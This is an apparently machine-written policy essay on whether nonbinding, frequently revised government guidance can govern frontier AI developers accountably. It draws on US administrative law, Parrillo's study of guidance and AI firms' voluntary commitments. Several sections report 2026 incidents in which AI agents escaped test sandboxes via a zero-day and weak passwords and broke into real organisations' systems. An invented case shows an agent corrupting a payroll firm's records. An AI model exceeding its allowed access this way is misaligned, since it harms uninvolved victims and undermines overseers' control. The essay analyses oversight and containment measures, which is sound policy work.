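# Can nonbinding, frequently updated guidance govern frontier AI accountably?

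## What guidance is, and why governments use it for frontier AI

Guidance is a public body's statement of how it interprets the law, how it will use its powers, or how it thinks firms should act. It has no legal force of its own. Tax authorities, drug regulators and workplace inspectors have issued it for generations. Governments now also use it to steer frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Much of this newer guidance is living guidance, which public bodies issue in numbered or dated versions and intend to revise often as knowledge changes.

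Unlike guidance, statutes and legislative rules bind firms. "Legislative rule" is the American term for a regulation with the force of law, which an agency makes under a power that a statute gives it, often to fill in the statute's details. To punish a firm for breaking a legislative rule, an agency only has to prove that the firm broke it. If a firm ignores guidance, the agency has to prove that the firm broke a statute or rule behind the guidance. Much of the technical advice that AI developers now receive has no such statute or rule behind it.

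### The American exemption from public comment

Congress set the procedure for legislative rules in section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register and takes written comments from anyone. After considering the comments, it publishes the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose, and normally waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Lawyers call this process notice and comment. Courts require more of agencies than the text of the statute suggests. An agency must answer significant comments, and a court may strike down a final rule if the agency ignored a serious objection.

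Section 553 also exempts two kinds of guidance, interpretive rules and policy statements. An interpretive rule states what the agency thinks an existing statute or regulation means. A policy statement states how the agency expects to use its discretion, for instance which breaches its inspectors will pursue first. Unless some other statute adds steps, an agency can issue either kind on the day it finishes the draft. It can revise an interpretive rule the same way, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*. Living guidance would hardly be workable in the United States without that freedom.

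The usual justification is that neither kind of document changes anyone's legal duties, so the public has less need to comment beforehand. That holds only if the document leaves those duties unchanged. A separate exemption lets an agency make a *binding* rule without notice and comment when it has "good cause", such as an emergency, but courts read it narrowly and agencies cannot plan on it.

### The British forms

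The UK has no general equivalent of section 553. A duty to consult comes from a particular statute, a promise to consult, or what fairness requires in the circumstances.

Ministers and regulators publish non-statutory guidance without any specific power from Parliament. Codes of practice usually rest on a statute that sets out how ministers make the code and what effect it has in court. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, for example, a driver who ignores the Highway Code does not commit an offence by that alone, but either side in a lawsuit can rely on the failure. Some codes of practice have no statutory basis, such as the voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI that the government published in January 2025.

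Public bodies have a legal duty to "have regard" to some guidance. Under the Licensing Act 2003, for example, councils deciding on alcohol licences must have regard to guidance from the Secretary of State. They may depart from it, but they have to consider it first and should be able to explain the departure. In the *Munjaz* case of 2005, the House of Lords expected a hospital to have cogent reasons for departing from the statutory code on mental health care. In each of these examples, any force the guidance seems to have comes from the statute or court that points to it.

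### How long each takes

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, found that 16 U.S. federal rules took about four years on average from start to publication, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen. The auditors chose the rules as case studies, so the average is only a rough guide to how long a typical rule takes, and routine rules move faster.

One unfinished rule shows why rulemaking can take years. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. It directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body for civilian cybersecurity, to require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 and took comments for about three months.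 According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), the agency then missed the statutory deadline for the final rule, lost more time to scheduling problems around a shutdown of its parent department, and aimed to finish in September 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November.

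The comment window took up three months of more than four and a half years. Answering the comments takes longer than collecting them, but CISA spent two years drafting before the public saw a proposal, and section 553 does not require White House review. Abolishing notice and comment alone would therefore save less time than people often suppose.

Even so, models arrive much faster than rules of this kind. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. By July 2026 it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol together with a stronger, unreleased model, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). With one to three months between numbered versions, a developer could release a dozen or more during one four-year rulemaking.

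CISA's own guidance is a fair comparison, since the agency and the period are the same. In May 2026, while the reporting rule was pending, CISA published guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and foreign partners for organisations adopting AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions by themselves in pursuit of a goal (Covington, *CISA Releases Guidance on the Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, 2026). In October it co-wrote the *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, on agents that exceed their instructions during training and testing. By 3 December it had published more guidance, on containing intrusions that attackers carry out with agents (Eddy, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, 2026).

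The October document came out 87 days after the first public disclosure of the kind of accident it covers, but the work had started earlier. Counting from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, it took about fifteen months. The plan told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency, to help bring AI into incident-response standards. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, presented that passage to a NIST workshop in May 2026. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had urged the government to work with AI companies to revise CISA's incident playbooks, and NIST had gathered written views on agent security in March 2026.

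Other guidance has been slow. NIST first published its general guide to handling computer security incidents in 2004. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, dates its revisions to 2012 and 2025. NIST issued no new edition in the thirteen years between those revisions, although it didn't have to follow any legal procedure to do so. The last revision took a year to go from public draft to final text. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, also voluntary, took two years. Congress asked for it in January 2021, and NIST published it in January 2023 after workshops and two rounds of drafts.

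Agencies can issue guidance quickly when they want to and have existing work to build on. The October document could be brief because it tied many of its recommendations to the 2025 incident guide and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, both of which were developed slowly and with extensive consultation. It is hard to tell from one example how often agencies could issue guidance this quickly without such texts to build on.

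### The incidents of summer 2026

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, but did not identify where it came from. On 21 July OpenAI confirmed that two of its own models had done it during a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the models had escaped an isolated test environment through a zero-day, a previously unknown software flaw. According to ABC News, they had identified Hugging Face as a likely source of the models and data they needed to finish the test.

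Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then searched more than 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests and on 30 July reported three incidents. Its models had been doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must break into a practice target. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the evaluations with it, had left the connection open. The models got into the real systems of three organisations through weak passwords and services that required no login. Two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026).

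The first search missed some records. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, that had gone undiscovered for about seven months. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Google and Meta also disclosed escapes. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reported that many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes were possible over the summer. This is a guess about undetected escapes, and Anthropic's wider search gives some reason to doubt the upper end, at least for Anthropic.

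### The October 2026 key practices

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote the response, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which came out on 16 October 2026. NIST acted through its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is part of the Department of Commerce and is not an independent regulator. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the federal government's current term for what most people call AI. The definition of an "SI agent" covers any generative model with software that lets it use tools and choose among actions, even if its abilities are not superhuman.

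The agencies addressed the document mainly to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They marked it "Ver 1.0" and called its practices voluntary. They expect new technical solutions to "continue to reshape the details of implementation", and they listed areas for future work, including a scale for incident severity. This makes the document living guidance, although there has been only one version so far.

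The guidance is advice, and it does not fit well into either of the exempt categories in section 553. The agencies were not interpreting a statute, and they were not announcing how they would use a power over developers, because they have little or no power on this subject. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 likewise only asks companies to let the government evaluate models before release.

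The ten practices follow the stages of an incident:

- Prepare: design and implement technical controls (1); build organisational and staff readiness (2).
- Detect: monitor for unexpected activity (3); validate and secure the monitors (4).
- Respond: collect, retain and analyse evidence (5); mitigate and shut down undesired activity (6).
- Recover: verify and strengthen containment before resuming (7).
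- Report: coordinate with affected parties (8); notify government (9); share information publicly (10).

Each practice contains shorter recommendations. Under practice 1, developers should give agents only the access their tasks require (1.1), state the task's scope and limits in the agent's instructions (1.3), and block channels an agent might use to copy its own model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (1.4). They should also build ways to cut an agent off quickly (1.7) and assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up (1.8).

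Recommendation 1.5, "Limit SI agent network access, via a strict allowlist where possible," bears most directly on the Anthropic incidents. An allowlist names the addresses an agent may reach and blocks everything else. Where the agent needs the network, the developer should route the traffic through a monitored gateway. An allowlist would have stopped Claude at the first outside address, regardless of what anyone had misunderstood about the connection. It gives less assurance against a model that can find a zero-day, as OpenAI's did, because the software that enforces the list may also have flaws.

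Some of the advice conflicts with what the industry does. The agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, but Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October that developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI for this because of the volume of data, as Johnson reported. The agencies also want outside auditors to check developers' controls, and company executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

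The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the measures that keep it under human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. American law already defined a cybersecurity incident, but that definition centres on harm to a computer system by someone without lawful authority. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST in March that it did not fit an authorised agent that does damage, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Seven months later the agencies had a usable definition, though those filings may not have prompted it. Changing the statutory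 definition would have taken an act of Congress.

Some cases are still hard to classify under the new wording. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, who denied that OpenAI's agent had run amok: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." If the instruction is "pass this test", everything the agent did served it in some sense. But the agencies' wording covers particular actions that nobody directed, and nobody at OpenAI directed a break-in at Hugging Face, so the event counts as a control incident. Anthropic's cases are less clear, because its staff had told the models to break into something. A footnote probably settles them, since it lists exploiting a misconfiguration introduced by human error as an example of a control incident. A developer that did not class such an event as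 a control incident could conclude that the practices on telling victims and the government did not apply.

### An invented case

In this invented example, a frontier developer called Tarn tests a coding agent in November 2026 on tasks that last several days. Its engineers cannot predict which software sites the agent will need, so instead of following recommendation 1.5 and writing an allowlist, they give it access to the whole internet and keep logs that nobody watches live. On the third day the agent runs short of test data. It finds a server belonging to Osier, a payroll company, guesses a password and corrupts a table of records while copying it. Osier pays 4,000 people late and learns the cause a week later, when someone at Tarn reads the logs.

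Tarn can defend its departure on the allowlist because the agencies wrote "where possible", but it has no such defense on the gateway, where they added no qualification. The departure alone has no legal consequence. Osier can sue for negligence, and prosecutors can consider the computer-crime statutes, but all of that law existed before October 2026. Osier's lawyers will want the court to treat 1.5 as the measure of reasonable care, and Tarn's will reply that the agencies called it voluntary and never had to defend it against objections. The dispute becomes harder to resolve if a Ver 1.1 with looser wording appears while the case is pending.

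Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Osier is in this position, because Practice 8 asks developers to coordinate with affected parties but Osier cannot make Tarn do it.

### The argument for governing by guidance

The case for relying on documents like this one has four premises:

1. AI capabilities change faster than legislative rules can.
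2. Guidance can keep up with them.
3. Firms will follow guidance although the law does not make them.
4. Courts, legislatures and the public can hold the issuing body to account without the procedures that apply to rules.

If all four are true, guidance can be fast, effective and accountable at once.

The timings support the first premise only for rules that prescribe technical detail. A regulation that required allowlists, gateways and single-use test machines might be out of date before it took effect. But a regulation that obliged developers to keep test agents out of other people's systems would have covered every incident described above, and no new model would make it obsolete. The speed of AI is therefore a good reason to put technical detail into guidance, but not to leave that guidance without a binding duty behind it. As for the second premise, the October document shows that agencies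 can keep up, but the thirteen-year gap in the incident guide shows that they don't have to.

The fourth premise needs a meaning of "accountable" other than "made by notice and comment", or it would be false by definition. Five tests ask for what those procedures are supposed to achieve:

- The text is public, including the earlier versions, so that a firm or a court can tell what the advice was on a given day.
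- The issuing body gives reasons that a critic could check.
- Affected people have a hearing while the text can still change. That means Osier as well as Tarn. An anonymous feedback survey, such as the one CISA attached to its notice of the May guidance, falls short, since it comes after publication and nobody has to answer it.
- A court or some other independent body can review the guidance.
- Departures have consequences, both for a firm that ignores the guidance and for a public body that abandons its own published text. The consequence may be as mild as having to explain oneself.

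Recommendation 1.5 passes the first test easily, because anyone can download it. It does poorly on the second, because the agencies printed a cross-reference to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework beside it but didn't explain why an allowlist is worth the burden on a developer. On the third, NIST had at least taken written views in March and opened its incident workshop to developers, academics and operators of critical infrastructure. The last test is hard to reconcile with calling the guidance "voluntary". The guidance fails this test if Tarn can ignore 1.5 without consequence, but if ignoring it would hurt Tarn as much as breaking a regulation, the agencies have in effect made a regulation without going through section 553.

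## Why firms follow guidance that does not bind them

Lawyers for American industry have complained for decades that guidance has practical binding effect, meaning that firms treat it as compulsory although the law does not. If they are right, decades of experience support the third premise, because a firm will follow guidance when refusing is too risky.

Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, examined the complaint for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on their procedures. He published his findings in 2019 in *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*. Between September 2016 and July 2017 he interviewed 135 people, most of them for 60 to 90 minutes and without a fixed list of questions. Between them, they knew eight areas of regulation: the environment, food and drugs, workplace safety, energy, agriculture, aviation, health care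 and banking.

He found his interviewees by referral. He began with the Conference's contacts in agencies and its members outside government, asked them who had experience with guidance, interviewed those people and asked them for more names. Of the interviewees, 26% were serving officials, 48% worked in industry, and 19% worked for NGOs or unions. Of the hundred who worked outside the agencies, 58 had once been agency officials and could describe both sides.

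This method is good for learning why a firm followed guidance, but not how often firms do. The sample was not random, and people who work with guidance every day may overrate its importance. Nearly half of the people sampled were experts on just two agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *Written Testimony of Nicholas R. Parrillo*, Parrillo (2018) told a House committee that he studied those two in more depth partly because of the EPA's size and the FDA's heavy reliance on guidance. Both agencies have a lot of power over the firms they deal with, whereas NIST has almost none.

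### What presses on firms

Firms often follow guidance because they welcome it. One drug company executive told Parrillo he would rather know what the FDA was thinking than wait twenty years for a regulation. Parrillo's interviews are more informative about firms that would have preferred not to follow the guidance.

Some firms follow nonbinding guidance because they need an agency's approval. A company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, and FDA guidance describes the studies that reviewers expect. A company that designs its trials differently may spend $100 million before learning whether reviewers will accept them. A former senior FDA official advised applicants to find out what the agency wants and then "do it and don't argue."

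The pressure to follow guidance depends a good deal on whom delay hurts. A carmaker cannot ship a new model until the EPA certifies its emissions, and a year's wait can put a competitor ahead. A paper mill renewing its air permit keeps the old permit until the new one arrives, so it can take the time to argue. Pesticide makers do nearly anything the EPA wants before a product is registered, but an EPA official said they are in a strong position to refuse afterward.

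Banks worry more about their continuing relationship with the regulator. Several agencies may examine the same bank, so it commonly has an examination team in the building about once a year. The rules are so complicated that no bank obeys all of them all the time. A former senior Federal Reserve official, who had also advised banks, said that a bank wants its examiners to treat its mistakes as honest ones, and that telling them a document was "only guidance" uses up their goodwill. But another interviewee thought that a bank would give up a $10 million or $20 million line of business to avoid annoying its regulator, but might fight for one worth $100 million.

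In health care, firms follow guidance because they fear being accused at all. The inspector general of the federal health department can exclude providers from Medicare and other public programmes, and excludes three or four thousand people and firms a year. Exclusion usually puts a hospital out of business. Even a provider with a good argument that the guidance is wrong about the statute can't risk losing, so it complies from the start or settles. Few disputes reach court, and only four of the 135 interviewees said that firms follow guidance because courts would defer to it.

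The last pressure comes from inside the firm. Drug companies leave most of their dealings with the FDA to regulatory affairs departments, whose staff usually trained as scientists or engineers. A lawyer who had worked at the FDA said these staff regard disagreement with the agency as failure and guidance as "the law". Compliance officers have a similar role in banks and hospitals. Companies have hired many more of them since 1991, when new federal sentencing guidelines encouraged firms to build compliance programmes. The general counsel of one Fortune 500 company could not remember anyone ever asking whether the company could ignore guidance.

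### Where firms ignore guidance

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has none of this leverage over most employers. It approves nothing in advance. It has so few inspectors that the average employer can expect a visit about once a century, and at the time of the interviews its fines were often $3,000 to $5,000. A consultant who had worked at OSHA for 29 years said that the average manufacturer or construction company followed its guidance "not at all". A former deputy head of the agency said that the very largest companies did follow it.

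Parrillo found the same weakness elsewhere. Banks read guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and usually act on it. The bureau also oversees well over 15,000 payday lenders, debt collectors and other nonbanks, many of which hope to escape its notice. David Vladeck, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, said that guidance could do little to raise standards even among reputable firms. He said the commission had to win individual cases to enforce its view, and could generally win only against firms that fell below what the industry already accepted, so it needed a legislative rule to require more than that.

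### Why officials insist on the text

A firm can ask the agency to accept a different approach. If officials consider such requests with an open mind, the guidance does not really bind anyone, whatever the pressures on the firm. Parrillo found that officials often refuse, usually for reasons other than a wish to coerce.

One reason firms follow nonbinding guidance is fairness between competitors. A firm that has paid to follow guidance expects its rivals to pay too, and it complains if one of them gets an exception. Adam Kushner, a former director of civil enforcement at the EPA, used to tell companies that they might find the agency's penalty policy arbitrary, but it was equally arbitrary for everyone.

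Agencies' workload also leads firms to follow guidance. The Army Corps of Engineers decides roughly 45,000 times a year whether a piece of property falls under the Clean Water Act, and its field staff work from a checklist. An exception takes much longer because officials don't trust the firm's evidence until they have checked it themselves.

Officials also fear criticism, because an exception for one company looks like favouritism to journalists and congressional committees. A former senior EPA official said that colleagues might tell a company it was right but that they still couldn't help it. Many officials don't know the difference between guidance and a rule. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said she constantly had to correct staff about this.

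In 1992 the law professor Robert Anthony argued that agencies often use guidance deliberately to bind firms while avoiding notice and comment. Parrillo agrees that guidance often binds firms in practice but thinks Anthony was mostly wrong about the motive. Congress created the approvals, inspections and penalties, and firms would feel the pressure whatever the official who wrote the guidance intended. If it were improper to issue guidance knowing that firms will obey it, most agencies could hardly issue any.

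That is a good answer to the charge of bad faith but a weaker one to the charge of evasion, because a well-meaning official can still use guidance to obtain what section 553 reserves for rules, without the firm having had a hearing. Parrillo finds rigidity hardest to defend when officials refuse exceptions simply because they are sure the policy is right. In that case, he says, the agency should make a legislative rule. Courts seldom catch this behaviour because they look mainly at whether a document's wording is mandatory.

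Parrillo's remedy is "principled flexibility", in which the agency gives written, public reasons for each exception and then allows the same exception in similar cases. This would partly meet the accountability tests that require checkable reasons and consequences when a public body departs from its own text. It also takes staff time that many agencies don't have. Requiring notice and comment for all guidance could be worse because, as he warned the House committee, an agency might then publish nothing and decide case by case.

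### How much of this applies to frontier developers

Parrillo finished his interviews before there was a frontier AI industry to ask about, so what follows is argument by analogy.

A requirement for prior approval is the most reliable pressure on firms to follow nonbinding guidance, but American AI developers mostly do not face one. They need no general licence to train or release a model, and the June 2026 executive order contains only requests. The government has other powers that matter to developers, such as export controls, but NIST does not hold them.

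Developers have continuing relationships with government. By the end of 2024, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, access to their models. But developers have less to gain from NIST's goodwill than banks have from their examiners'. A bank will break a rule sooner or later and want leniency, whereas NIST has no rules for a developer to break and no penalties to waive.

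The consequences of being accused are harder to judge. Frontier developers are few and conspicuous, which normally makes enforcement easier, but the conduct that matters happens inside private test environments, and even the victims can miss it, as two of Anthropic's did. Bad publicity may not hurt much either. In studies Parrillo reviewed, when news broke that a company had wronged its investors or customers, its share price usually fell by more than the expected penalties and damages, about seven times more in cases of accounting fraud. When the victims had no dealings with the company, as with most pollution, the fall roughly matched what the company would have to pay. Hugging Face and Osier, the payroll company in the invented case, were both attacked as outsiders. Customers who let a developer's agents into their own systems might still take an escape as a warning about the product.

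As for compliance staff, frontier developers employ many people who care about safety, but they may not defer to an agency. The nearest parallel is large manufacturers with their own safety departments. One lawyer told Parrillo that the most sophisticated of these companies "know more than OSHA" and find its guidance frustrating. Developers may feel the same about NIST, whose advice on monitoring conflicts with their usual practice.

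The threat of binding rules may matter more for AI than any of these other pressures. Makers of antibiotics for farm animals changed their claims about growth promotion after the FDA issued guidance, partly because they expected a statute or rule to the same effect if they didn't. AI developers have a similar reason to follow guidance, but only while they think legislation is likely.

### How AI companies have kept their promises

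There is some direct evidence, but it concerns promises that companies made at a government's request rather than guidance from an agency. A company would presumably feel more bound by a promise it signed publicly, so these results may make the third premise look stronger than it is.

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Their promises included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and labeling AI-generated audio and images. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company,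 agreed on 76% of the scores, and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. (The results section gives 22.9%, but the average cannot be that high with eleven zeros and no score above 66.7%.) They averaged 34% on rewards for reporting flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which also helps them sell the models.

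The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. Twenty companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, documents that describe how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its models. They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. Publishing a framework was the easiest of these commitments to meet, but eight of the twenty companies had not done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

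Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks that companies did publish against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs this process. The median score was 18%.

| Company | White House commitments: indicators with public evidence | Seoul frameworks: score for the text |
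|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The table shows the eight companies that appear in both studies. Of the companies that appear only in the White House study, Apple scored 13%, the lowest in that study, and the other seven scored between 37% and 53%. Of those that appear only in the Seoul study, G42, an Emirati company, scored 24%, xAI 16%, Magic 11% and Naver 10%. SaferAI, the organisation that scored the Seoul frameworks, had helped G42 write its framework.

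The two columns measure different things, so the drop from left to right does not mean that companies behaved worse after Seoul. Wang and colleagues looked for signs of what companies did, while Stelling and colleagues graded what the frameworks commit companies to, against a standard they call aspirational. But a company that copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each point would score 54%, three times the median, so the difficulty of the standard doesn't explain most of the gap.

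The frameworks were weakest on commitments that would restrict the company. No company scored above 10% for a process to discover kinds of risk it had not already listed. All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. On pausing development, most wrote that they "may consider" it or would act "as appropriate". Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

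Some firms also weakened their promises. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. By then xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues had scored at 34%, and the new version might score higher or lower.

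### Real and symbolic compliance

A firm complies symbolically when it adopts the visible signs of compliance, such as a policy, a committee or a job title, without changing the risky activity. Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, responds to the October document by installing a monitored gateway for its test agents. It writes a policy that cites recommendation 1.5 and puts someone in charge of it. The gateway records everything, but nobody reads the records until a week later. Tarn would do well on most scorecards, but Osier's staff would still be paid late.

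Outsiders can rarely tell the difference from published documents. Anyone scoring the paperwork for Anthropic's tests would have given credit for isolation, even though the connection was open. They could also underrate a company that protects its model weights well but sensibly says little about how.

The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69% on the White House indicators, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, part of a high score reflects what a company would have done anyway.

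*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who build AI products. It finds that awareness of responsible AI has grown, the work has become more routine and professional, and companies increasingly adopt toolkits, guidelines and documentation. But the people building the products often lack the training, expertise and organisational support to do the work well, and the tools often don't fit their products. In these conditions, symbolic compliance can develop without anyone intending it, for example when a company adopts a guideline and an engineer with a deadline merely fills in the form.

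The review can't show how common this is, because most of its evidence is what practitioners say about their own work. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Deng and colleagues nevertheless think policymakers should put substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance and make use of the way companies prepare for expected regulation.

More specific guidance would make symbolic compliance easier to detect. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends that companies consider turning vague commitments into controls, meaning definite measures that a reviewer can check, and suggests that staff would find these easier to follow. An allowlist is such a control, because a reviewer can read the list and try to reach an address that isn't on it. The words "where possible" in recommendation 1.5 make compliance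 harder to check, unless the developer must record why an allowlist was not possible.

### What would settle the third premise

The premise that firms will follow nonbinding guidance is false as a general claim. Small employers ignore OSHA's guidance, and most AI companies published no evidence that they had kept their promise about model weights. Frontier developers may still follow the October document, and this could be tested.

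An outside auditor could sample long-running agent tests at each developer, some from before October 2026 and some from a year later. The auditor would count how many ran behind an allowlist or a monitored gateway, how many had a reliable person or system watching the traffic, and how often a developer that left out a safeguard had recorded a reason. The auditor would disregard published policies. If the burdensome safeguards became much more common, and the summer's incidents alone could not explain the increase, the premise that firms follow nonbinding guidance would hold for those safeguards. It would fail if developers mainly produced more documents.

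Parrillo's evidence suggests that whether developers follow guidance will depend less on its quality than on whether a public body controls something they need or can punish the conduct the guidance warns against. Government could apply that pressure. Developers would then have much less freedom to refuse, and a stronger claim to be heard before the agencies settled the text.

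## When a court will treat guidance as a rule

An American firm that thinks an agency has used guidance to avoid notice and comment can sue. It normally has to show that the document is really a legislative rule, which a court will set aside if the agency skipped the procedure in section 553. It also has to show that the court may hear the case before the agency has used the document against anybody. Judges find both questions hard to decide. In August 2026, two federal appeals courts gave opposite answers about the same policy, nine days apart.

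### Telling guidance from a legislative rule

Most of the leading cases come from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many of the suits against agencies.

In January 1973, during a natural gas shortage, the Federal Power Commission announced which customers it thought pipelines should cut off first. It ranked them by what they used the gas for, whatever their contracts promised, and it took no comments beforehand. Electricity generators, which ranked low, went to court. In *Pacific Gas and Electric Company v. Federal Power Commission* (1974), Judge MacKinnon held that the announcement was only a policy statement. He reasoned that an agency applying a policy statement in a later case, unlike one enforcing a legislative rule, has to defend the policy "just as if the policy statement had never been issued." The Commission had promised to hear attacks on its priorities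 whenever a pipeline filed a plan, so it had not yet bound anyone. MacKinnon added that if the Commission had not announced its policy, it would have decided the same cases under a secret one.

Thirteen years later, in *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit paid more attention to how an agency treated its own document. The FDA had set an "action level" of 20 parts per billion for aflatoxins (poisons from mould) in corn, and a coalition of organisations and private citizens sued. The court asked whether the action level had a present binding effect and whether it left officials genuinely free to use their discretion. The judges gave great weight to wording, noting that the choice between "will" and "may" had decided earlier cases. The FDA had written that action levels "define" when food counts as adulterated. It also expected producers to obtain exceptions, which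 would be pointless if the level bound nobody. Its lawyers conceded that it would have great difficulty prosecuting anyone whose corn was below 20 parts per billion. Because the FDA had bound itself, the court struck down the action level.

Judge Kenneth Starr dissented. He considered it decisive that the FDA would still have had to prove with scientific evidence that the corn was adulterated before it could punish a producer. His test is easier to apply, but it leaves out producers who never go to trial. The FDA could keep action levels if it stopped treating them as binding. Its *Action Levels for Poisonous or Deleterious Substances* (2000), which it labels guidance for industry, still includes aflatoxin.

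Interpretive rules have a test of their own, from the D.C. Circuit's *American Min. Congress v. Mine Safety & Health Admin* (1993). A regulation required mine operators to report any diagnosis of certain lung diseases within ten days. The Mine Safety and Health Administration then sent out policy letters explaining which chest X-ray results counted as a diagnosis, and the operators complained that the letters created a new duty. The court asked four questions:

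- Without the document, would the agency lack an adequate legal basis for enforcement?
- Did the agency publish it in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of rules?
- Did the agency expressly invoke its power to make legislative rules?
- Does the document in effect amend an earlier legislative rule?

A "yes" to any of these questions makes the document a legislative rule, although later judges have given little weight to where an agency publishes it. The court upheld the X-ray letters because the duty to report came from the regulation.

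*Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) concerned whether an agency needs notice and comment to change its interpretation of a regulation. In 2006 the Labor Department said that mortgage loan officers were generally exempt from overtime pay, and in 2010 it reversed that position without asking for comments. Since 1997 the D.C. Circuit had required notice and comment when an agency changed a definitive interpretation of its own regulation, and industry groups wanted to keep that requirement. The National Mining Association's *Amicus Brief, Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* also argued that an agency that reverses itself without comment must give up deference, justify the change and not apply it retroactively. The Supreme Court unanimously abolished the D.C. Circuit's requirement. The Administrative Procedure Act prescribes the same procedure for amending a rule as for making it,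 so an agency can change an interpretation without comment if it didn't need comment to issue it.

### The decisions of 2026

In February, Judge Taranto (2026), in *Apple Inc. v. Squires*, upheld instructions from the director of the Patent and Trademark Office to the board that re-examines issued patents. The instructions set out six factors for refusing a review when the parties were already fighting over the patent in court. Apple and other technology companies complained that the board was refusing too many reviews. Taranto, writing for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, called the instructions a policy statement because they bound only the board, and the director could always overrule it. Directors had generally let the board's decisions stand, but he did not think this made the instructions binding on directors. Another agency could try the same approach by issuing guidance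 that binds its staff but not its head. This may not work everywhere, because Taranto also relied on the fact that nobody has a right to such a review and courts generally cannot question a refusal.

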